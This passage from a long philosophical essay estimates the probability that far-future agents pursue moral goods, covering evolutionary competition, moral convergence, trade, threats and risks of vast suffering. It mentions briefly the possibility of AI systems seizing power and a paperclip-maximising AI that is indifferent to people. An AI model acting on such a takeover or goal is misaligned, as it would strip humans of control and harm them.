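- People who care most about the distant future will have more than their share of influence over it.
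- Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as Christiano judges them.
- If people with such values have most of the influence, the future will be good.

Crawford thinks we shouldn't be confident of any of them. To test them he uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how competing types spread through a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. Suppose patient altruists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. The altruists reach 60% in ten time steps and eventually approach 100%. If their rate is only 1.1, they spread more slowly. Crawford says they would reach 5% within seven steps, but his equation gives 16 or 17.

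He then adds fanatics, such as Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists, who also have a vision of how the world should be and can work for it just as patiently. If one such group starts at 0.2% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.8, the altruists rise to just over 20% and then decline. When the altruists peak, the fanatics already make up about half the population.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The altruists start at 5% and always spread at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists still come to outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group's average rate is 0.92.

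It is hard to say which example is more realistic. Impartial kindness appeals to many people in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatics recruit well when people are frightened. Altruists may be better at forming accurate beliefs and cooperating, but fanatics are more willing to seize power. Altruists may also hesitate to take drastic action because they know how badly it could turn out, whereas a politician who thinks only about her own career can change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford concludes that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

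Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, points out in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) that selfish people can be patient too, since an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has reason to plan that far ahead. He also doubts that caring about events a million years away gives anyone much advantage over corporations and governments, which are already strategic. He guesses that altruism will survive as a minority value, with altruists and egoists mixed in roughly the proportions found among powerful people today.

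All this weakens Christiano's optimism, but it doesn't justify near certainty that altruists will disappear. For that, competition would have to favour one aim over all the others. If altruists, egoists and fanatics can all postpone what they want until the competition is over, it hardly favours any of them, and each group's final share of resources depends mostly on its initial share. Patient altruists who begin with 1% of all resources would keep about 1%. Crawford's altruists lose only in the example where he gives their rivals a lasting advantage.

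### Will anyone be able to choose?

Something might also stop competition before it removes agents who pursue moral goods. Guive Assadi, of the Center for the Governance of AI, examines this possibility in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. This happened without anyone choosing it for humanity, which would have been impossible with Stone Age technology.

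Digital minds that copy themselves and compete for work might gradually lose every trait that doesn't make them better workers, much as whales lost their feet. If their values changed along the way, they might choose a very different future from the one we would, even if they later managed to stop competing.

Modern life may lead us to underestimate this danger. Most people today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on what works best at any one stage. Assadi thinks neither condition is likely to last forever, since growth has physical limits.

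He considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that help people compete but that almost nobody wants. No such government has ever existed, although the largest political units have grown from small bands to superpowers. It would also have to endure, because even a million years is a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

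Separate groups could also coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences and taking turns at numbered spots, and policed the system themselves. Better lie detectors, or machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty, might allow similar agreements on a much larger scale. But technology can also help cheats. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking software that would have let a country fake the dismantling of its nuclear weapons.

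Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of space will similarly protect groups of galaxies by cutting them off from one another.

If none of the three comes about, Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future. That gives a lower bound:

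P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of these)

Assadi doesn't give numbers. If we choose 80%, 80% and 75%, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 48%. These figures assume that civilization survives and that AI systems don't seize power first. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, the bound falls to about 38%.

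Assadi sets out to show that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future, and he succeeds. But the same formula makes it hard to defend treating one as nearly certain, because any one of the three conditions might prevent it. To raise the bound to 99%, a forecaster has to put each factor at about 99.7%. Otherwise she has to argue that a world government, a treaty or safe borders would make no difference, as Hanson does for governments that regulate reproduction without stopping evolution.

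Assadi also needs to show that an evolutionary future would be bad, since it isn't bad by definition and good results can come about without anyone aiming at them. She thinks it would be strange if what wins and what is good always coincided, so competition could deprive us of most of the value the future might have had.

### How likely is it that competition removes them?

Competition will remove nearly all agents who pursue moral goods only if it continues unchecked, it lasts for a great many generations, and caring about moral goods is either a real handicap or a goal that agents tend to lose. Suppose a forecaster gives the first condition a 50% chance, the second 70% if the first holds, and the third 50% if both hold. The chance that all three hold is then about 18%, and it would be only 73% even if the forecaster gave each one 90%.

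Any estimate is rough, but a credence of 10% to 50% that competition will remove agents who pursue moral goods seems reasonable. Much less than 10% would be too low, because Hanson's mechanism is real and altruists have only untested ways of escaping it. But anything near 99% would be far too high, since Hanson's model doesn't determine which values will prevail in most settled space, and patience may let altruists keep up while giving up almost nothing.

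The answer depends mostly on whether agents can pass on their goals unchanged over a very long time. If they can, altruists can put off pursuing moral goods until the competition ends and lose almost nothing. Reliable copying would also make it easier to lock in values and leave selection less variation to act on. If agents can't pass on their goals, waiting is a mistake, because the altruists' descendants will no longer share those goals. Nobody has yet tested whether a mind's goals survive even 1,000 rounds of copying and redesign, so we can't be very sure either way.

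Suppose she is much more pessimistic than this and thinks there is a 90% chance that competition removes these agents. If she gives any who survive a 10% chance of controlling a sizeable share of resources, she should put the overall chance of that outcome at 1%, which is 10,000 times her figure of one in a million.

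## Would reflection lead future agents to the good, and is a minority enough?

Even if competition leaves our descendants free to choose what to do with their resources, they could choose badly. One argument for a very small credence is that really good futures are too rare for anyone to reach without aiming for them, and that people who think hard about what to aim for will disagree.

### Five factors

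MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a single mistake could remove most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. They think value may be like the product of several factors, as in our earlier toy model.

Suppose the factors are happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds, and population size, each scored from 0 to 1, and a society's value is the product of its scores. One society scores 0.95 on four factors but 0.05 on its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.77, but its value is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.04. Another society scores 0.77 on everything, so its value is 0.77⁵, or about 0.27. The best feasible future in the five-factor model is worth about 0.48, so the even society is mostly great, while the lopsided one has less than a tenth of the best feasible value. If we draw the scores at random, three in four societies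 have a value below 0.034.

Some things do seem to combine this way. Forethought gives the example of someone whose life is going well in every respect except that she has severe depression. Her well-being may be much closer to the median person's than to that of people with the best lives.

But much of the pessimism comes from multiplying the scores. Earlier, this model gave a 1.5% chance of a mostly-great future. That chance rises to 13% if we still multiply but let one shared cause set all five scores, and to about 69% if we average five independent scores instead. Nobody knows which version is closest to the truth, so the model is more useful for explaining how the target could be narrow than for showing that it is.

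The better evidence that the target is narrow is that many serious mistakes are possible and a safe option is hard to find. If people own digital minds the way they now own software, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds can vote instead, they may soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special weight to human values.

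Well-being is another example. A hedonist and someone who values friendship and knowledge for their own sake mostly agree about how to help people today, because health, money and education are useful on either view. But a civilization that could design minds from scratch might fill galaxies with machines in constant bliss. The hedonist would approve, while the other would think our descendants had wasted nearly all of their potential. The inhabitants might never complain, because people who can engineer their own preferences can make themselves content with almost anything.

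### Fussy and easygoing views

The target is narrower on some moral views than on others. Forethought calls a view *fussy* if it implies that a mostly-great future is very unlikely (less than 1%, say) unless people try harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Other views are more *easygoing*.

Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. There are about 20 billion galaxies that we could affect, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the best possible future, our descendants would have to settle nearly all the others and use them in very nearly the best way.

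Many views on which value has an upper limit are no more forgiving than views without one. Suppose a paradise around one star gets us more than halfway to the limit, and we count bad things separately, on a scale with a matching lower limit. Then one star system full of misery gets us more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilization with 10²² stars could have paradise around all but one of them and still fall short of mostly great.

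We can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit, so that one miserable star hardly matters. Forethought objects that this also has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a larger number of happy ones, the future is no better than extinction, but adding a paradise around a single star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small and rather implausible group of views is easygoing.

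Their objections are good, but fussy views have problems at least as bad. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a choice between a guaranteed solar-system paradise and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a paradise 20 times as large. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble is worth twice as much. MacAskill found both that conclusion and the alternatives problematic, and called the whole subject a mess.

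A forecaster who agrees should spread her credence over several views. In one of Forethought's examples, someone splits her credence equally among three views. One sets no upper limit on value, and on that view a solar-system paradise is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. This assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable on all three views. Forethought thinks that the more plausible ways of comparing them give the unlimited view more weight, which lowers the average.

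In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse listed some views on which a great future is easier to reach. For example, someone might only want her own part of the universe to go as she likes and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. He thinks such views are less tenable than they first seem, but "not totally doomed".

### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Even a narrow target is reachable if people aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power will come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching that point if he reflected under the right conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such wide convergence is unlikely.

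People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal. Agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty and starts pursuing what they want for its own sake. People also haven't reflected much yet, and their values may diverge as they reflect more. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they could be far apart.

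Forethought makes this more precise by modelling reflection as a random walk. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so if they reflect 10,000 times as long, they end up 100 times as far apart. The model uses two dimensions, which a reader called unmotivated in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary and added that people would diverge faster in more dimensions. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes nothing pulls people towards any particular view. If good arguments tend to pull people towards the same view, they might converge instead, and whether good arguments do this is what we want to know.

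Better advice from AI may help people reflect. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. This should clear up many disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or bad logic. It won't do much for people who don't want to know the answer, or who will accept only answers that fit their religion or politics. People may also choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

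People also might not follow the advice. Suppose you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people wouldn't cancel their partner's birthday present because of this, and many would think there was something wrong with a person who did.

### With moral facts and without them

If there are moral facts, people who look hard enough have something to find, and Forethought accepts that this makes convergence more likely. But the facts may turn out to be alien to nearly everyone. Whether people would act on them depends partly on how moral belief works:

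- Some philosophers think that believing stealing is wrong already makes you more averse to stealing. If so, selfish people have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would cost them something.
- Others think you can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If so, a whole society could know what is right and ignore it.

When asked to give to charity, some people would rather not hear about their obligations, and others accept that they have them but don't give. This is a reason to doubt that moral knowledge would move everyone, but it doesn't show that it would move almost nobody. Some people do change their lives because of a moral argument.

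The prospects for agreement look worse if there are no such facts. The philosopher Hopster uses "antirealism" for any view that denies that there are moral truths independent of our minds, or that we could know them. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, particularly the version in which what is good for you to promote depends on what you would want after ideal reflection. But reflection leaves a huge number of choices open.

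Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Parfit observed that quenching a strong thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy don't share any distinctive quality, so looking harder at the experiences may not help them agree. When they reflect, people also have to decide how much to trust their intuitions, how to resolve contradictions, and how far they are willing to let their values move.

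This gives the forecaster a way to reach her number. If there are ten open questions with four reasonable answers each, and people pick answers at random, two people agree on all ten about once in a million times (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). But the result depends heavily on the assumption that people pick at random. If shared psychology or good arguments make them 90% likely to agree on each question, and the questions are independent, they agree on all ten about 35% of the time. Disagreement about one question also doesn't always eliminate most of the value.

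Some readers of Forethought replied that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want, which would bring their aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. Both people may have changed almost beyond recognition by the end of such a long period of reflection.

### Three scenarios

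We can ask whether people's values would converge on reflection without settling whether moral facts exist. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, people with very similar values end up far apart because of small details in how they reflect. At the other end, people with very different values converge, perhaps because their values turn out to describe different aspects of the same thing.

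Forethought picks out three scenarios, all of which assume good conditions for reflection:

- Almost no one who starts with different preferences converges on the right view.
- Humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems.
- A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

Many people believe in convergence among humans only, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than either of the other views. If the target is very narrow, what humans have in common isn't specific enough to lead them all to it, so something outside human nature would have to. Perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for its rivals, or perhaps having a good experience inclines whoever has it to believe that it is good. But anything like that should also affect aliens and AI systems that can follow arguments or have experiences.

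*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful about humans. It points to how similar human brains are and how much people have already converged, and it expects much more agreement on whether slavery is wrong than on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Disagreement about questions of taste may not matter, because people can settle those for themselves. But this reasoning doesn't extend to how many people to create or what to do with distant galaxies, because those choices use up resources that someone else would have used differently.

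A forecaster who thinks almost no convergence is the most likely scenario should still give some weight to the others. The numbers below are only an illustration, and are fairly pessimistic. Even with broad convergence, the chance of a mostly-great future in this illustration is just 10%, because competition, false beliefs or early lock-in could still prevent it.

| Scenario | Credence | Chance of a mostly-great future | Contribution |
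|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no convergence | 75% | 0.01% | 0.0075% |
| Humans only | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Broad convergence | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The total is about 2.3%, and nearly all of it comes from broad convergence, just as a single draw towards the target dominated the mixture formula earlier. To reduce broad convergence's contribution to one in a million, she would have to cut her credence in it from 20% to one in 100,000. She would then be 99.999% sure that it is false, although philosophers have argued about the question for more than 2,000 years.

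Broad convergence may also deserve more attention than its probability suggests. Forethought imagines someone with a billionth of all power in a world where almost no one converges. If she spends her life increasing her power a hundredfold, she might raise the value of the future, by her own standard, by one millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. Under broad convergence, with an expected value of 10% if we survive, raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would gain just as much, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person could do better. This argument bears on what to work on, but it doesn't make broad convergence any more likely.

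### Would richer people be more generous?

So far we have asked what most people will want, but a good future might only require a few people to have the right aims, or everyone to have a small preference for doing good. A small preference could be enough because, as people spend more on themselves, each extra pound adds less to their satisfaction, whereas helping a second stranger does as much good as helping the first.

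Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

U = 10,000,000 × ln(x) + y

where x is the number of pounds she spends on herself and y the number she spends on doing good. An extra pound for herself adds 10,000,000/x, and an extra pound for others always adds 1. She therefore spends the first £10 million on herself and every later pound on others. With £5 million she gives nothing, and with £1 billion she gives away 99%. If our descendants are millions of times richer than we are, a very weak wish to do good could end up directing nearly all their resources.

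Billionaires don't behave much like this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Forethought estimates that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This estimate is inferred indirectly from the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million in assets gave in 2022, since billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

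Forethought admits that most of the other 94% is probably reinvested rather than spent on luxuries. Giving may make up 20% to 50% of what billionaires actually spend. They may give away more of their savings later, or their heirs may spend the money. So the 6% is weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people generous, but it suggests the simple model leaves something out.

It leaves out the possibility that selfish wants never fade. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, keep wanting more galaxies for his collection, or insist on a bigger monument than his rival's. If he values a galaxy of his own statues 1% more than a galaxy of happy strangers, and neither want ever fades, he will spend everything he has left on statues. The economic argument gives us good reason to expect that the most insatiable wants will use up most resources, but not that those wants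 will be kind.

A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that wealth might also help because people who are richer, happier and safer may have more time and patience to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that rich people also have many other things they could do with their time.

### What could a minority buy?

If most people don't care about the good, those who do may be able to trade with them. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, even though he owns only a tiny share of the world's wealth, because he wants the coins more than other people do. Forethought thinks that trade between people with different moral aims could work similarly, and that this is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

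In its main example, most people want an ordinary sort of paradise, and a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of everything. Without trade, they get the equivalent of 200 million galaxies. If they trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other reachable galaxies, they get nearly 20 billion, about 100 times as much. The majority gets the whole Milky Way and is better off too.

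People can also trade because they differ about when they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. People who care about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well, which might cost very little. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing the contracts.

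Concentrated power would make trade less likely to help. Suppose 1% of people have the right values, and those in power are a random sample. If 1,000 people share power, at least one of them almost certainly has the right values. If ten people share it, the chance is about 10%, and with a single dictator it is 1%. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out that the expected share of power in good hands is the same in every case. Concentration is harmful because a little power in good hands can buy so much that 10% isn't ten times as good as 1%. MacAskill confirmed that this was the intended argument. (People who seize power may also have worse values than average.)

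When people bargain may also matter. While they are still fairly poor, many might gladly give up a claim on distant galaxies for a comfortable life. Once everyone is comfortable, they will care more about the wants that never fade, and it will be much harder to compensate them for giving those up.

### When everyone wants everything

Trade works badly between groups that each want as many resources as possible. If one wants to fill every galaxy with its favourite experience and the other wants to fill every galaxy with monuments, neither can gain a galaxy without the other losing one. Similar values don't necessarily help. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and each would find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with each other.

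A use of resources that partly satisfies both altruists and a larger group could help, but only if the larger group gives up very little. Suppose altruists control 1% of all resources, and everyone else belongs to a single group that wants something different and always wants more of it. By keeping its own share, that group can get 99% of what it would get from controlling everything. It would agree to put all resources to a shared use only if this gave it more than 99%. If the two groups had equal resources, each would accept anything above 50%.

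So it matters how much the altruists start with. Forethought roughly guesses that, when the bargaining happens, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with insatiable wants as in the population overall. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with insatiable wants. This depends on altruists being much more likely than others to care about things on a cosmic scale, which seems true today but may not be once everyone is rich. The altruists would also have to agree with one another.

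If value grows in proportion to resources, a 1% share for altruists is far too small to produce a mostly-great future, but it would still give them 200 million galaxies. A forecast that nobody would devote a sizeable share of resources to moral goods would then probably be wrong. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future with, say, 1/100,000 of the best feasible value as barren. It could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

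### Threats

The arrangements that let people trade could also let them make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has less to use for doing good. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would consider either outcome worse than if Alice had never been there.

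Even a few such threats could be disastrous if the worst uses of resources are much more bad than the best are good. Forethought considers a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If the worst uses are as bad as the best are good, the future is worth at most 99 − 1, or 98% of the maximum. If they are 100 times as bad, it is worth 99 − 100, or −1%, which is worse than extinction.

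The table summarizes when Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming a minority has the right values and nothing else stops it from trading.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If something prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, we subtract bad from good, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily | Probably | Probably |
| The same, but bad things weigh much more heavily | Probably not | Probably |
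| Value has an upper limit, and we count good and bad separately | Probably not | Probably |
| Value has no upper limit | Probably not | Probably not, unless the best uses of resources also suit other groups |

It isn't clear that anyone could prevent threats. Laws today ban blackmail and threats of violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that lawmakers could clearly define every threat that would destroy value, or that all the groups would agree to such a law. They also say they haven't looked into threats in much depth. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

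MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of partial convergence followed by trade is enough to put the future's expected value "comfortably above 1%", setting aside futures with enormous amounts of suffering, which they acknowledge is a big exception. Still, rejecting this route takes a lot of confidence. Suppose it requires a minority with the right values, enough power for that minority, other groups with compatible wants, and protection from threats. To put the whole chain at one in a million, a forecaster would have to give each step only about a 3% chance, even assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

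### Getting there gradually

Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a remote island. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. They argued that we will probably miss the island whatever we do, because convergence is unlikely and trade faces serious obstacles. They thought it wiser to improve the ship, so that it keeps moving into better waters, than to steer for the island.

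This is sensible practical advice, and aiming at great futures often leads to the same recommendations, such as preventing anyone from seizing total power. It also gives the forecaster another route to consider, because small improvements can multiply. In the five-factor model, a society that scores 0.4 on every factor has a value of only about 0.01. Raising every score by 10% increases that value by 61%. After seven rounds of this, each score is about 0.78 and the society is mostly great, although nobody had a picture of the best future.

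But people have to know which changes are improvements, which is hard when those affected can't speak for themselves. Society could also reach a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better arrangement exists that would take a difficult transition to reach.

A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that most people follow the ethics of those around them, but some try to find out what is good, and over many generations they might bring the rest closer to it. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are more persuasive on average, and that worse ones may spread more easily. The reader thought that this minority would still have some influence toward the good even if truth made no difference to how well an idea spreads, and that true views were unlikely to spread less easily than false ones.

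We can add such a pull to the random walk. Suppose prevailing values move one step in a random direction each generation, and seekers of the good also pull them a hundredth of a step towards the right view. After 100 generations, drift has typically moved them about ten steps and the pull one. After a million generations, drift accounts for about 1,000 steps and the pull for 10,000. A weak pull could therefore outweigh drift in the very long run, but it would hardly matter if values became fixed this century.

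## Does the same reasoning apply to agents who would do harm?

If nobody can be nearly certain that our descendants will ignore moral goods, then nobody can be nearly certain that they won't cause vast suffering. This symmetry objection applies to an optimist who rejects as too low a one-in-a-million chance of kind agents but has never considered how likely cruel ones are.

Most of the earlier reasoning carries over, including the point about flawed arguments. Suppose an optimist's argument puts the chance of vast suffering at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and she would put the chance of vast suffering at 2% if it were, her credence should be about 0.1%. A great many different futures contain vast suffering, so she can't dismiss it as a narrow target. People also have motives for inflicting suffering, and have tortured one another for confessions,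 revenge, religion and fun.

The objection doesn't show that vast suffering is as likely as vast happiness. Someone can consistently assign a 5% probability to a very good future, 1% to a very bad one, and 94% to everything in between, but she has to defend each figure separately. Even someone nearly certain that future agents won't pursue moral goods still has to estimate how much harm they will do. Agents who don't care about happiness may not care about suffering either, in which case how much suffering they cause depends on what else they do.

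### When a good chance and a bad chance cancel

Take those figures of 5% and 1%. Suppose the very good future is worth 1, on the scale where extinction is worth 0. The very bad future uses just as many resources, but its suffering is five times as intense as the happiness in the good one, so we count it as −5. If all the other futures are worth about nothing, the expected value is

0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0

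In general, if *p* is the chance of the good future, *q* the chance of the bad one, and the bad one is *k* times as bad as the good one is good, the expected value is *p* − *kq*. It is positive only if *p* is more than *k* times *q*.

| Chance of very good future | Chance of very bad future | How many times as bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1 | +0.04 |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5 | +0.045 |
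| 5% | 1% | 100 | −0.95 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 5 | −0.05 |

The last row applies to our original forecaster if she is nearly certain that the future won't be very good but less sure that it won't be very bad.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a bad future worth −5. The expected value is zero, but eliminating the bad future would add 0.05, as much as doubling the chance of the good one. Someone who rounds both chances down to zero also gets an expected value of zero, but she will act very differently because she thinks there is little to gain or lose.

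### Does anyone aim at what is bad?

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts that the worst possible futures are much more bad than the best are good, which means a high *k*. He is still optimistic because he thinks the best futures are more likely than the worst. His reason is that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Someone who pays for a stranger's operation usually wants the stranger to get well, whereas a mugger usually wants the money and would be just as pleased to get it without hurting anyone.

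Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, quantify a similar asymmetry. They assume, as what they call a wild guess, that future agents will, in expectation, spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would share after reflection as on the exact opposite goals. If that is right, deliberate harm would have to be 40 times as bad, per unit of resources, as deliberate good is good for the two to cancel out. The assumption is also compatible with agents spending most of their resources on things we would consider neither good nor bad.

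Some people do want others to suffer. A soldier may want his enemies dead so that his side will win, or he may hate them enough to want them to suffer even if his side gained nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that societies usually keep such wishes in check, because laws forbid hurting people but not helping them. If 5% of a society want some group to suffer and the other 95% object, probably fewer than 5% will get to act on that wish. This is reassuring as long as the 95% can see what is going on and have the power to stop it, but it would not help anyone living under a cruel ruler who had a star system to himself.

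### Harm without malice

The future could be terrible even if MacAskill's asymmetry holds, because a lot of harm is a side effect. Farmers built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and slave owners wanted to get rich. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use both as examples of side effects that harmed the victims more than the intended effects benefited anyone else.

Tomasik (2011) describes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* how indifferent descendants could do this on a far larger scale. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most of them would die young and painfully. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life in so much detail that the simulated animals felt pain. Engineers might find it useful to run enormous numbers of programs that learn through something like pain. Rivals might plan wars by simulating them with soldiers who could suffer, which would add to the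 suffering even if no war took place. Rivals might also threaten each other with suffering, as in the case of Alice and Bob.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little deliberate good could make up for a lot of careless harm. A human body uses about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and only a small part of that on intense experience. Minds designed for happiness might therefore produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed for work would produce happiness or misery by accident.

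Suppose that 1% of resources go to minds designed for happiness, which produce 1,000 units of it per unit of resources, and that the rest are used carelessly and cause one unit of suffering per unit of resources. The total is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about +9. If the careless uses cause 20 units of suffering instead, the total is about −10. The answer therefore depends on how bad the careless uses would be, which nobody knows. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, since an animal loses more offspring from one fatal injury than it could gain from any single meal. But engineers needn't copy this when they design digital minds.

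Side effects matter even more if our original forecaster is right that agents will put almost no resources into moral goods. Almost nothing would then offset the careless harm, and whether survival is better than extinction would depend mainly on the side effects of whatever agents do instead. Her forecast gives her no information about what those side effects will be.

### Do today's good intentions tell us anything?

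An agnostic can accept that most people today mean well but deny that we can infer much from this about agents a million years from now. Suppose people learn to redesign their minds and make themselves less anxious, which also makes them a bit more impulsive. These more impulsive people then choose the next round of changes, and after thousands of rounds their minds may have little in common with ours. Everyone in recorded history has had roughly the same kind of brain, so we can't learn from history how kind people would be with a different one.

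This is a good reason to be less sure of any forecast, but its effect on the 40-to-1 ratio depends on what values drift toward. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they drift far from ours. If the agents whose values drift become indifferent to happiness and suffering, deliberate good and deliberate harm both fall by half, and the ratio stays at 40 to 1. But if those agents care as strongly as before and are equally likely to want happiness or suffering, the ratio falls to about 2.8 to 1.

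Indifference seems much more likely than cruelty. "As much happiness as possible" and "as much suffering as possible" are both very specific goals, and agents whose values drift at random will probably end up with neither. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. It would have nothing against happy people, just as we have nothing against paperclips. So the agnostic's argument doesn't make cruelty as likely as kindness, but it does make deliberate good less likely, which means careless harm makes up a larger share of what we should expect.

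### Would our descendants share our considered values?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection, rather than relying only on what people want now. These future and idealized preferences could be the same, unrelated, opposite, or anything in between.

If our descendants care about moral reflection, they will probably be better at it than we are, because they should be more intelligent, know more about the world and what other beings experience, and have better philosophy and more time. So we should expect them to end up closer to our considered values than to the opposite. If they don't care about reflection, their values may drift at random, but there are far more ways to have unrelated values than opposite ones. On average, future agents should fall between agreeing with us and wanting something unrelated.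 Those who agree with us will use a lot of resources to produce what we value, and the rest will use very few to produce what we hate.

They cautiously conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that care about well-being, but not on an overwhelming majority of them. When they extrapolated from today's world, they couldn't tell whether the result was good or bad. Their model gave a positive value if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. This difference matters a great deal because there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person.

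A critic of this argument doubts that sharing our values would be enough. The civilizations that spread will be those that think life is worth spreading, whether or not they are right. Our descendants might therefore agree with most people's considered values and still create enormous numbers of miserable beings along with the happy ones.

The critic also argues that good things may be harder to produce than bad ones. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of only intense but mindless pleasure, which doesn't seem very good, with a world of only intense pain, which seems very bad. If value depends on several things at once, as in the five-factor model, getting one of them wrong can remove most of the value, whereas pain is bad on its own. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks value is complex, but not for a hedonist, who thinks happiness is as simple as suffering.

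They also disagree about the 40-to-1 ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use it to argue that even people who care only about reducing suffering might want humanity to survive, because our descendants might discover beings who are already suffering elsewhere and help them. They suppose that:

- there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains such beings, or other things we would care about;
- if it does, agents will use 25% of their altruistic resources to help;
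- a unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

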